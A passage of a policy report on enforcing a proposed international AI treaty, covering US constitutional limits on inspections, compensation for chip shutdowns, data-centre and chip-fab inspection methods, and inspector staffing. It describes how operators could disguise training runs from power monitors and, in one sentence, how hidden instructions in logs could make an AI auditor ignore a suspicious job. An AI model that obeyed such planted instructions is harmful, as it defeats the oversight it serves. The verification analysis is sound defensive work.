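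The Act also limits many chemical sites to one routine inspection a year and, for the less dangerous categories, caps the national total at 20. Continuous monitoring of hundreds of data centres would need different limits. Another clause, in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation*, bars the government from making anyone waive a constitutional right in return for a contract or benefit. If Congress copied this clause into an AI law, the regulator might be unable to make consent to inspections a condition of a training licence.

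Challenge inspections are a more serious problem because, if the owner refuses one, officials need a criminal warrant and probable cause to believe that someone has violated the Act. Under an AI treaty, the evidence might come from a Chinese intelligence source that Beijing would not reveal to an American judge. If the judge found the remaining evidence too weak, the United States would miss the inspection deadline and break the treaty.

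The President can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, according to the U.S. Code. The Convention contains no such right. If the United States wrote this exception into its AI law, China could do the same, and inspectors in both countries could not enter the sites most likely to hide a government project.

#### The nuclear version

Congress also passed a law in 2006 to implement the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which took effect for the United States in January 2009. The law kept much of the chemical weapons procedure, including consent, warrants and limits on commercial data. But an administrative warrant is enough for access. The government can base its request for a warrant either on a neutral plan or on specific evidence that a site's report was wrong or incomplete.

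That rule would suit AI better, because a mismatch between a chip seller's records and a buyer's declaration could justify an inspection before anyone could prove a crime. The rule closely follows the reasoning in *Marshall v. Barlow's*, so it has a good chance of surviving a challenge. Officials who want to collect evidence for a prosecution should still get a criminal warrant.

The protocol's national security exclusion covers activities of direct significance to American security and places associated with them. The IAEA could accept this from a recognised nuclear-weapon state, but China could not accept it in an AI treaty, because the United States would be one of the two countries that most needed inspecting.

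### What the Bond case teaches about drafting an offence

The chemical weapons Act also contains a criminal offence, whose broad wording was at issue in *Bond v. United States*. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. She spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Act defined a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, and made its use an offence unless the purpose was peaceful or otherwise permitted.

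The Supreme Court observed that the Act, taken literally, would cover a parent who considered poisoning a goldfish with vinegar. It therefore interpreted the offence in light of the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" and the treaty's focus on war and terrorism. Justice Scalia agreed that Bond should go free but thought the Act plainly covered her. He complained that the majority had made a broad law unintelligible.

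The MIRI draft could also cover harmless activity. It acknowledges that its definition of AI may be too broad and should not include spellcheckers. It also counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. If perhaps a hundred gamers lent their graphics cards to a shared medical research project, they could jointly pass the 16-H100 limit, and each might be part of an undeclared cluster. A court would probably look for a way to acquit them, and its reasoning could help a company that had deliberately spread its chips over many small sites. Congress could avoid this by making the organiser responsible for declaring the network and exempting people who contribute a home computer.

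Article II treats anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without authorisation as trying to create superintelligence. Governments can agree to assume this about each other, but an American prosecutor must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a judge cannot tell jurors to presume what a defendant intended. A safer criminal law would leave superintelligence out of the offence and punish specific acts, such as holding more than the permitted number of chips without declaring them.

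### Who pays when chips move or stop?

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use this power to centralise chips. Their draft lets owners keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are and be monitored. Smaller owners might have to send their machines to a bigger site and use them remotely.

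These owners would have a reasonable claim to compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, even though they kept a right to some of the proceeds. A university that lost physical control of its chips could make a similar argument. Its loss might be modest if the government paid for the move and the new site, because researchers often rent remote computers.

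It is harder to predict whether the government would owe anything for ordering owners to switch off their chips. During the Second World War the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for other mines, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that it owed the owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. But chips, unlike gold left in the ground, soon become obsolete. At $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $310 million. If they stay useful for five years, a one-year shutdown wastes about $62 million, before counting lost business. Courts would weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the character of the government's action. The government would probably owe nothing for a pause of a few weeks, but it might have to compensate owners for a pause with no end date.

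The government should rarely have to compensate owners for inspections alone. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a rule giving union organisers access to farms was a taking of property, but it distinguished safety inspections required as a condition of a licence. That distinction might not cover inspectors who occupied an office in a data centre for years.

Congress should probably offer chip owners some payment even where the Constitution doesn't require it. An owner who expects to lose $500,000 of chips without compensation has a strong reason to hide them during the 120 days allowed for declarations. The promise of a fair price or free hosting would make hiding them much less worth the risk.

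### Would these powers help an authoritarian government?

A government that knew where all the large computers were and could switch them off would have considerable power over its critics. Opponents of a treaty argue that chip registers and the monitoring of researchers would give an authoritarian state the tools it needs. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of abuse but think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, and propose narrow authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

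The comparison with a private superintelligence is persuasive only to people who think a company could soon build one, and it doesn't help anyone the government mistreats under the treaty. The safeguards therefore have to protect people regardless of the comparison, and some are stronger than others.

Narrow authority is the most useful kind. A register of clusters above 16 H100s would list mostly companies and universities, and a statute could forbid officials to use it for anything except the treaty. But such limits can erode. American law has strictly protected tax returns since 1976, yet in April 2025 the tax service agreed to share some immigrants' information with immigration officers. The treaty's coverage might also widen by design, because better algorithms would push the size threshold down towards home computers. Scher and colleagues themselves say monitoring consumer computers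 would be morally undesirable.

Multilateral control would do less for citizens. China would object if the United States hid a training run, but it would have no particular reason to object if the US government used the chip register against a newspaper, and the same is true in reverse. Foreign involvement makes things worse in one respect, because Article IX has American and Chinese officials interview researchers and provides only that the researcher's home state may oversee the interview. A Chinese-born critic of Beijing who works in California and has parents in Shanghai could find that interview frightening. Article IX gives researchers no right to refuse the interview or bring a lawyer, and an American statute should provide both.

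Transparency conflicts with other parts of the draft. The draft suggests adopting the intelligence agencies' "third party rule", under which a recipient cannot pass on shared information without the originator's permission. It acknowledges that the rule may keep information even from oversight bodies, so a congressional committee might be unable to learn why officials had watched a particular scientist. Publishing the number of inspections, warrants, interviews and shutdowns each year would reveal few secrets, and a security-cleared judge or auditor could examine individual cases.

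The danger also depends on the country. Chinese police have had explicit powers since 2018 to enter internet companies' premises and copy information, so a chip register would add little to the Communist Party's existing powers. The risk is greater in countries where courts and newspapers still restrain the government but may not in ten years. For those countries, the reply from Scher and colleagues is adequate for the chip register if the law limits how the register is used and courts can enforce the limits. The reply is much weaker for monitoring researchers, because that creates files on people who may have done nothing wrong. A law that expired every few years unless Congress renewed it would at least make each new government defend the files in public.

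## What would inspection teams do, and how many people would they need?

Inspectors at a data centre have to establish whether all the declared chips are still there and what the chips have been computing. Counting the chips mostly takes patience, but nobody has yet shown how to check the computing at a large site if the operator is determined to cheat.

Suppose a company has declared 100,000 H100s, in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. It has permission to run existing models for customers but not to train new ones. A thorough inspection might take a week.

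### Checking the hardware

The inspectors would start by comparing serial numbers with the register. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) likewise found no technological obstacle to periodic inspections or continuous monitoring of data centres.

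A server's software can report the serial numbers of its chips, but the operator controls that software, so inspectors should open some servers and read the labels. A random sample is enough to find a large theft. If the operator had emptied 1 percent of the servers, the chance of missing all of them in a sample of 300 would be:

- 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent

If a pair of technicians needs 15 minutes per server, two pairs could check 300 servers in about 38 hours. Smaller thefts take much longer to find. If an operator removed 100 chips, enough to complete a forbidden run elsewhere in 117 days, inspectors would have to open roughly 2,700 servers for the same 95 percent chance of noticing. They would therefore have to rely mainly on cameras and seals on the racks to detect such thefts between visits.

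Inspectors would also trace the cables to check that bandwidth between groups of chips stays within any limit. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. They think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. But 128 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit by themselves in about 91 days. A group of 16 would need two years, though some of the largest existing models might run poorly on so few chips.

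### Checking what the chips computed

#### Power readings

Power meters could alert inspectors to large training runs without giving them access to customers' data. During a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a way to find this rhythm with a single meter for the whole facility. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

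An operator could disguise the rhythm by drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. Small-scale tests suggested that an operator using this disguise would need 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. Even so, 100,000 H100s could finish a disguised run at the MIRI limit in roughly five to ten hours, before the inspectors had a full day of readings.

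These results come from simulated power data, so they need a trial at a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated a main training run that accounted for 90 percent of the peak power used for AI computing. An operator who diverted 1 percent of the chips would probably escape notice, and at this site those chips would be enough to complete a forbidden run in 12 days.

A sensor on each chip would be more precise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and recorded its current while it did permitted work. A program trained on these recordings raised an alarm when the current didn't match that work. It detected all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

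At a site with 100,000 chips, that false-alarm rate would mean more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, too many for inspectors to manage. They could instead respond only when many chips triggered alarms together, but nobody has tested how well that would work. Attaching the probes could also be difficult, because the tested card draws power through a cable, while the H100s in most large servers plug directly into a circuit board.

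The operator could also sabotage the recording of permitted work. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed every instance of one type of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the original recording closely and know enough about AI workloads to tell whether it had been falsified.

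#### Traffic, logs and reruns

Inspectors could also make it hard for the operator to rewrite its records later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that timestamps all data entering or leaving the data centre and computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes. Inspectors would still have to account for how the chips spent their time, because a training run can continue for days with little outside traffic.

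Cloud companies already record much of what an accountant would need. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), their systems track chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for billing and other business purposes. An accountant could compare these figures with invoices and electricity bills, and check that a customer who supposedly rented 5,000 chips exists and paid for them. These checks are less useful when a company runs its own models on its own chips, because there are no invoices.

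Inspectors must also be able to read the logs. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Scher and colleagues note that each side also had to supply any playback equipment and formatting information the other needed. An AI treaty should require the same for unusual log formats.

Rerunning some of the declared jobs would be the best test of whether the logs are true. The operator would first hand over its complete log, so that it could not change the entries after learning which jobs the inspectors had picked. To repeat 1 percent of this site's work at the same pace, inspectors would need about 1,000 H100s that both governments trusted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such clusters among the things that still have to be built. It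 also calls for better tests for code and data that an operator has designed to fool a rerun.

Most of their analysis concerns activity that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would do about ten times the computation the MIRI draft allows in a training run. Methods that work at that scale may be too imprecise for the MIRI limit.

#### Interviews

Interviews need no new technology. An investigator could ask night-shift technicians which halls were closed to them, who replaced failed parts and whether any servers were missing from the work schedule, then compare their answers with the logs. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance with little preparation. The level of assurance depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they can lie. A run on 100,000 chips would probably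 involve dozens of staff, but two or three loyal engineers might manage a run on 1,000.

The final report should list every discrepancy, the operator's explanation and the evidence that would settle it. It should also state which activities the inspectors could not verify, because the MIRI draft would require the operator to switch off the chips running them.

### Who should be on the team

The table summarises how ready each step is and who would carry it out.

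| Step | Ready in 2026? | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Match chips to the register | Yes | Hardware engineers |
| Check seals and cables | Mostly; tamper-proof server enclosures need development | Hardware engineers |
| Read power and network data | Meters exist; detection methods need field trials | Hardware and machine-learning engineers |
| Compare logs with declared work | Yes, but operators can falsify logs | Accountant, machine-learning engineers |
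| Rerun a sample | No | Machine-learning engineers |
| Interview staff | Yes, with uncertain results | Investigator, lawyer |
| Write the report | Yes | Whole team |

A team of ten could cover these steps with four hardware engineers, two machine-learning engineers, an accountant, an investigator, a lawyer and a security officer. At sites with permission to train, the machine-learning engineers would also have to read the training code, because the MIRI draft allows monitored runs to use only methods on an approved list. They would need to recognise a forbidden method even if it had a harmless-sounding name.

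The security officer would protect the company's secrets by controlling the inspectors' devices and recording which files they open. Without this protection, AI companies might fight the treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. It recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. That would reduce companies' objections and the number of inspectors needed, but would leave most clusters covered by the MIRI draft uninspected.

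### How existing inspectorates find and train people

The IAEA mostly hires specialists for limited terms. Its *Job Description* (2025) for a nuclear safeguards inspector offers a 36-month contract after an open competition. According to an older IAEA article, new inspectors attend an introductory course and train for months before their first inspections. When the article was written, the agency had 250 inspectors and inspected more than 900 facilities.

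Training continues after that. A vacancy notice on UNjobnet describes an IAEA training officer who assesses what inspectors need to learn and develops courses on new equipment and methods. In 2025, ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate, listed a containment and surveillance course with laboratory exercises for its inspectors.

The IAEA also trains young professionals from countries with little nuclear industry, some of whom later become inspectors. The traineeship began in 1983 and lasts ten months, though the IAEA planned about eight months for the 2025 class, which had at most eight places. An AI inspectorate that needed thousands of people could not rely on a programme of that size.

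The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, recruits chemists, engineers and weapons specialists. It trains them partly through mock inspections at real plants. Before the Covid-19 pandemic it made 241 industrial inspections a year, at about 5 percent of the plants it could have visited.

The NRC gives its reactor inspectors the longest preparation, up to about two years. They take courses, practise on reactor simulators and accompany experienced colleagues, and they must satisfy an examining board before working alone. This suits permanent inspectors, who have to notice when something at a familiar plant has changed.

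No government has a comparable course for AI inspectors. The course below is inferred from these precedents, with a mock data centre in place of the reactor simulator.

| Subject | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Treaty law, conduct and protection of secrets | 3 |
| Servers, chips, cables and seals | 6 |
| Power and network measurements | 4 |
| How training and running models differ | 6 |
| Chip and compute accounting | 3 |
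| Interviews and evidence | 2 |
| Mock inspections | 2 |

In the mock inspections, instructors would remove chips, forge seals and run disguised training jobs. Recruits would then spend six months under supervision at working sites and take an oral and practical exam. Specialists could skip the parts they already knew, but everyone should have to find a planted violation before qualifying. Inspectors should repeat the test every year or two, because hardware and evasion methods change quickly.

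### How many inspectors?

Filling one post around the clock takes about five people. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,750 of them after holidays, sickness and training. With two posts at each of 500 sites, the calculation is:

- 500 sites × 2 posts × 5 people = 5,000 people

Five hundred data centres is within the earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 large data centres worldwide. A national body would cover only its own country's share. If a foreign inspector filled one of the two posts, the body would need only half the staff for that share.

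The next table shows how remote monitoring would change the total. It assumes that each remotely monitored site needs one full-time person to help watch the readings and respond to alarms.

| Sites | None monitored remotely | Half monitored remotely | 90 percent monitored remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 550 | 190 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 | 950 |
| 1,325 | 13,250 | about 7,300 | about 2,500 |
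| 10,000 | 100,000 | 55,000 | 19,000 |

The teams of ten would require about 900 more people, assuming four visits a year to each of 500 sites, with a week for each visit and another for preparation and reporting. Turnover would raise the total. If inspectors left after three years and spent the first year qualifying, the agency would need 7,500 people to keep 5,000 qualified inspectors at work.

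No international inspectorate has ever needed nearly this many inspectors. The IAEA made more than 3,000 verification visits and other field checks in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, an average of about 38 people on any given day. Two inspectors at each of 500 data centres would mean 1,000 people on duty at all times.

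Some national inspectorates are much larger. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects meat and poultry plants, has employed roughly 8,000 people in recent years. A workforce of 5,000 would therefore be expensive but possible for a large country. If each inspector's full cost is $250,000 a year, ten inspectors at a site would cost $2.5 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the price of 10,000 H100s.

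The NRC's permanent inspectors mostly work normal hours. On the same schedule, two inspectors at each of 500 data centres would come to only 1,000 people. That may be enough for smaller sites, since a forbidden run on 1,000 H100s takes almost 12 days and a daily visit should leave time to stop it. But at a site with 100,000 H100s, an operator could start a run after the inspectors went home and finish it before morning.

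Remote monitoring has the same problem at the largest sites. The MIRI draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, but 100,000 H100s could finish an undisguised run in under three hours. For now, inspectors should stay day and night at sites with more than about 10,000 H100s and visit medium-sized sites daily. They could monitor the rest remotely, adding surprise visits because the monitoring probably has security flaws.

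An inspector walking between the racks can't see what the chips are computing, so the permanent staff would mainly protect the meters and cameras, supervise repairs and disconnect servers in an emergency. If the meters couldn't reliably detect training, doubling the number of inspectors would achieve little.

Staff shortages would matter most in the first year, because new recruits would not qualify before the draft's 120-day deadline. The agency would have to borrow technicians from BIS, national laboratories and data-centre companies. If it found 1,000, they could cover 100 sites around the clock. Chips at other sites might have to stay switched off, which inspectors can check with seals and a power meter much more easily than they can monitor chips in use.

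### Pay and conflicts of interest

The pay gap is largest for machine-learning engineers. Most US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised base salaries above $300,000 for experienced research engineers, not including shares. But the 900 people in the visiting teams would include only about 180 machine-learning engineers. Paying each of them $500,000 would cost $90 million a year. Most other recruits would be technicians, accountants and investigators, for whom the government can compete more easily.

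Congress already lets several banking regulators set their own pay scales. It could do the same for an AI inspectorate and recover the cost through licence fees, as the NRC does for most of its budget. The agency should not depend on any one company's fees, though, or it might hesitate to close that company's largest site.

Inspection teams could also recruit AI researchers who lose their jobs because of the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that some may, and cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Former AI researchers would know the tricks an operator might use, but they might also own shares in their old employer, have friends there or hope to return if the ban ended.

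Some existing rules would help:

- The NRC bars its staff from owning shares in many of the companies it regulates, and limits permanent inspectors to seven years at one plant.
- The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years in the organisation.
- Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined.

An AI inspectorate should require new staff to sell their shares in AI companies, and keep them off work involving their former employer for at least two years. Moving a site's two permanent inspectors every three years would give them time to learn the site without becoming too close to its managers, especially if they moved at different times. A one-year ban on joining a company they had inspected would be fairer and easier to enforce if the agency paid them for that year.

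### Could AI tools reduce the headcount?

AI tools could save the most time in checking logs and alarms. A model could compare millions of job records with power readings, match photographs of serial numbers to the register and translate technical documents. This would help the visiting teams but replace few of the 5,000 permanent staff, because people would still have to guard the instruments and open the servers.

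AI auditors might also protect trade secrets, since a company could let a program examine its code without showing it to a foreign engineer. But Barnett and colleagues gave automated auditors their lowest readiness rating, used for technology without even a working prototype. The United States and China would also have to agree on a model that neither could secretly influence. An operator might also hide instructions in its logs to make the model ignore a suspicious job.

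A sensible rule would allow AI tools to report suspicions but never to clear a site. This rule would be harder to follow if inspectors received thousands of alarms a day, because a model that selected which alarms they read would in effect clear the rest. Inspectors could check a random sample of the dismissed alarms. If they examined 300 and found no violations, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the dismissed alarms were real. But a single missed alarm might be a forbidden training run, so people should still examine every alarm involving enough chips to reach the training limit before the next visit.

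Chips that securely counted their own operations could eventually reduce the number of inspectors needed by more than AI auditors could. H100s already have operation counters, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an operator who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if work began at the end of 2026, inspectors could not rely on them at most sites until about 2032 to 2034.

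## How would an agency inspect a chip factory?

An agency has to count chips until the chips can securely count their own operations, and the factory is the best place to start. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make the chips. Barnett and colleagues estimate that there are dozens of highly advanced fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Keeping ten inspectors permanently at each site would take 300 people for 30 fabs, compared with 5,000 for 500 data centres. But Barnett and colleagues also think fab inspection needs significant work before it is ready for use.

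### From design file to server

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips but does not manufacture them. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), most chip designers now rely on outside manufacturers, called foundries. Designers use specialised software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA, along with a process design kit, which contains the technical rules of one fab. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that these companies help the authorities limit the tools to legitimate organisations doing permitted work. An inspector could fairly easily check who holds a licence, but would need an engineer's help to tell what a licensed customer was designing.

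A foundry uses a chip's finished layout to make masks, according to HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*. Masks are patterned plates used to print the circuit onto the wafer, one layer at a time. An advanced chip needs dozens of them, and each set works for only one design. Inspectors could therefore seal the masks for AI chips between production runs, and the fab could then print those chips only by breaking the seal or using a second set. Inspectors would also need to watch the mask workshop, because TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most AI chips, produces most of its own masks.

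Processing a wafer takes about three months. Scher and colleagues say that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that probably only two or three plants support the process used to make most AI chips. The machines that print the finest layers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them.

The time these machines spend working gives inspectors a check on the number of wafers. Suppose an EUV machine prints 160 wafers an hour and the chip has 14 EUV layers:

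- 1,000 wafers × 14 layers ÷ 160 per hour = 87.5 machine-hours

If the machine's log shows 100 hours, the fab has to explain the other 12.5, which would be enough for about 140 more wafers.

After processing, the fab tests each die, the small rectangle of silicon that will become one chip. Working dies then go to a packaging plant, which mounts them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H100 uses five working stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten report that in 2026 only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produced HBM, and that no other company did advanced packaging at a scale or yield comparable to TSMC's. Other companies, such as Foxconn and Quanta, then build the packaged chips into servers.

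The table covers this main supply chain. China has its own version of most of the steps.

| Step | What an inspector can count | What a violator might hide | Main companies and places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Software licences, finished designs | An AI chip described as something else | Nvidia and other designers, mostly American |
| Masks | Mask sets | A duplicate set | TSMC, Taiwan |
| Wafer processing | Wafers, machine-hours | Extra wafers | TSMC, Taiwan and Arizona |
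| Testing | Dies that pass or fail | Good dies recorded as failures | TSMC and contractors, Taiwan |
| HBM | Memory stacks | Good stacks recorded as failures | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Packaging | Finished chips, serial numbers | Chips without a number | TSMC, Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Servers, chips, spare parts | Chips recorded as broken | Foxconn, Quanta and others; Taiwan, Mexico, US |

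### What Article VI would require

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring of new AI chips from fabrication until they are installed in a declared cluster. The monitoring would cover logic chips, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly. The draft leaves the definitions of an AI chip factory and of the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist.

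If inspectors cannot track a plant's output, the plant must stop making AI chips until the Coalition Technical Body declares the tracking acceptable. This rule is much stronger than the one for challenge inspections, which a suspected country can veto. A government that kept inspectors out of a known AI chip factory would break the agreement unless it stopped production there.

Article VI also controls sales. Members can normally sell AI chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment requires the Executive Council's consensus. The United States could therefore veto new machines for China, and China could veto them for a fab in Arizona. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country could build fabs as a member and keep using them after it left. Sales of either chips or equipment to non-members would be denied by default.

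Article V lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, but Article VI would require every new AI chip to be tracked until it reached a declared cluster. Read literally, these articles would let a university keep the eight chips it already had but never replace them. An implementing law could fix this by allowing registered sales to small owners.

### How many dies could a factory hide?

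An inspector first needs to know how many dies fit on a wafer. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) gives a standard estimate, which subtracts the dies lost around the wafer's curved edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 814 square millimetres, the size of an H100's, and ignoring any dies set aside for testing, it gives:

- π × 150² ÷ 814 ≈ 86.8
- π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 814) ≈ 23.4
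- 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63 dies per wafer

*A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) lists 72 H100 chips per wafer instead, a difference of 9,000 dies over 1,000 wafers. Inspectors can get the exact number from the fab's printing plan and confirm it by looking at a wafer, so they should not rely on either figure.

1,000 wafers with 63 dies each contain 63,000 candidate chips. The yield is the share that work. Suppose the true yield is 60 percent and the factory reports 58 percent.

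| | True figure | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 63,000 | 63,000 |
| Working dies | 37,800 | 36,540 |
| Scrapped dies | 25,200 | 26,460 |
| HBM stacks needed | 189,000 | 182,700 |

The factory has hidden 1,260 working dies, enough for almost 79 clusters at the 16-chip limit. Someone who packaged the dies and ran them together could reach the draft's training limit in just over nine days.

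#### Why the reported yield is not enough

A two-point difference in yield would not look suspicious. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) describes the production of a chip for a particle detector. The team expected at least 90 percent of the chips to be fully functional, got 85.88 percent, and considered the result roughly in line with expectations. An H100 is made with a much newer and more complex process, so an outsider would find its yield even harder to predict.

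*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) treats the number of working chips as random and uses a standard yield model to estimate it. In its usual form, the model is:

- yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^−α

Here A is the die's area, D is the number of defects per square centimetre and α describes how much the defects cluster. With an area of 8.14 square centimetres and an α of 3, a defect density of 0.10 gives a yield of 48.7 percent, and a density of 0.09 gives 51.9 percent. That change in D, which only the factory can measure, would shift the yield by more than three percentage points, or about 2,000 dies in this example.

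An inspector who relied on statistics would have to accept a range of die counts wide enough to hide a forbidden project. It is better to count the scrapped dies as well as the working ones, because dies are separate objects and the two counts should add up to exactly 63,000.

#### Using scrap, memory and packages as checks

In the example, the factory would have to show inspectors 26,460 scrapped dies but would have only 25,200. It might make up the difference with blank pieces of silicon. Fakes would be about 4.8 percent of the pile, and inspectors who tested 62 randomly chosen pieces would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The factory could use real faulty dies instead, but at this yield it would need about 50 extra wafers, which the wafer count should reveal.

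Inspectors should also see the scrap destroyed, because some of it may still be useful. A complete H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells the main version with 132 switched on so that it can use dies with a few faults. A die with 120 good blocks would fail Nvidia's test but still have about 91 percent of that version's processing capacity. Sadi and Guin (2020), in *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators*, found that AI accelerators could tolerate faults in 5 percent of their processing elements with less than 1 percent loss of accuracy. Their results are for running trained models, and training may tolerate fewer faults. The implementing law should extend the draft's rule on destroying broken chips to dies that never left the fab.

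Inspectors could separately check the memory supply. The hidden dies would need 6,300 HBM stacks, so the packaging plant would have to explain why it received 189,000 stacks and reported using only 182,700. It could claim that the rest failed, but inspectors could ask to see the failed stacks. They could also compare the plant's records with those of the memory company, which is probably in another country.

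Packaging also causes losses. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) cites research in which more than 99.99 percent of individual connections succeeded, but only 81.46 percent of small dies with over 2,000 connections each bonded successfully. Inspectors should keep failed packages too, since each contains a die and its memory.

To hide the 1,260 chips completely, someone would have to falsify the scrap, the memory records and the package count so that all three agreed. This would be difficult if the companies were independent. These checks would not stop a factory from storing the dies and waiting for memory from an unmonitored supplier. Some AI chips also need no HBM. Cerebras, an American company, makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that holds its working memory on the same piece of silicon. Counting wafers is the most important check because it applies to every design.

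The agency should decide in advance how to respond when a fab's die counts don't match. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, argues that anomalies in computing should automatically trigger inspections, because states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful ally. A similar rule for fabs could require inspectors to seal a plant's remaining AI wafers and search the plant if it could not account for 100 dies within two days. No government would then have to make an accusation.

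### Watching the factory gates

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is also a precedent for watching a factory from outside. American inspectors lived next to a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna in Utah. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile and sometimes X-ray its load, but they had no right to enter either plant.

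Inspectors at Votkinsk faced the same basic problem as they would at a fab that makes both phone chips and AI chips. The plant had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and continued to make the SS-25, a permitted missile with a stage that looked similar from outside. The scanner let inspectors tell the two apart without learning much else about the design. The system also depended on Soviet cooperation, and in March 1990, during a dispute about the scanner, the Soviets moved several missiles out without letting inspectors X-ray them.

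A gate check works well for missiles because they are so large. An SS-20 weighed about 37 tonnes, while the 1,260 hidden dies would weigh less than 2 kg in total:

- 8.14 cm² × 0.0775 cm thick × 2.33 g per cm³ ≈ 1.5 g per die
- 1,260 × 1.5 g ≈ 1.9 kg

An employee could carry chips out in a backpack. Whole wafers are nearly as easy to move, since a standard carrier holds 25 wafers and fits in a car. Inspectors at a plant with thousands of workers would have to search people, rubbish and chemical containers as well as lorries.

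They would also struggle to identify what they found. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function and capabilities are hard to judge from its appearance. A processor for a network switch can be as large as one for AI, so an inspector might need to test it electrically or take it apart. Portal monitoring is still useful, especially for stopping undeclared machines from entering the plant, but it can only supplement the counts made inside.

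### Working inside a clean room

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors could monitor the inside of a fab. They would install instruments on the chip-making machines, or on their power supplies, to measure output. They would also compare the building with its declared plans to find secret rooms, and check whether the fab had bought materials that its reported output didn't require. Together with the gate checks, these methods would cover both underreported production and undeclared machines.

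Inspectors could do most of this work without spending much time among the machines. A modern fab moves wafers in sealed carriers on overhead tracks, and its software records where each one goes. Inspectors could put their own readers on the tracks and read the number that the fab engraves on every wafer. A few times a month, at random, staff could take the inspectors through the clean room in protective suits to check that the readers were still in place. A speck of dust can ruin a die, so the company should be able to set the rules for clothing and equipment but not to refuse a visit.

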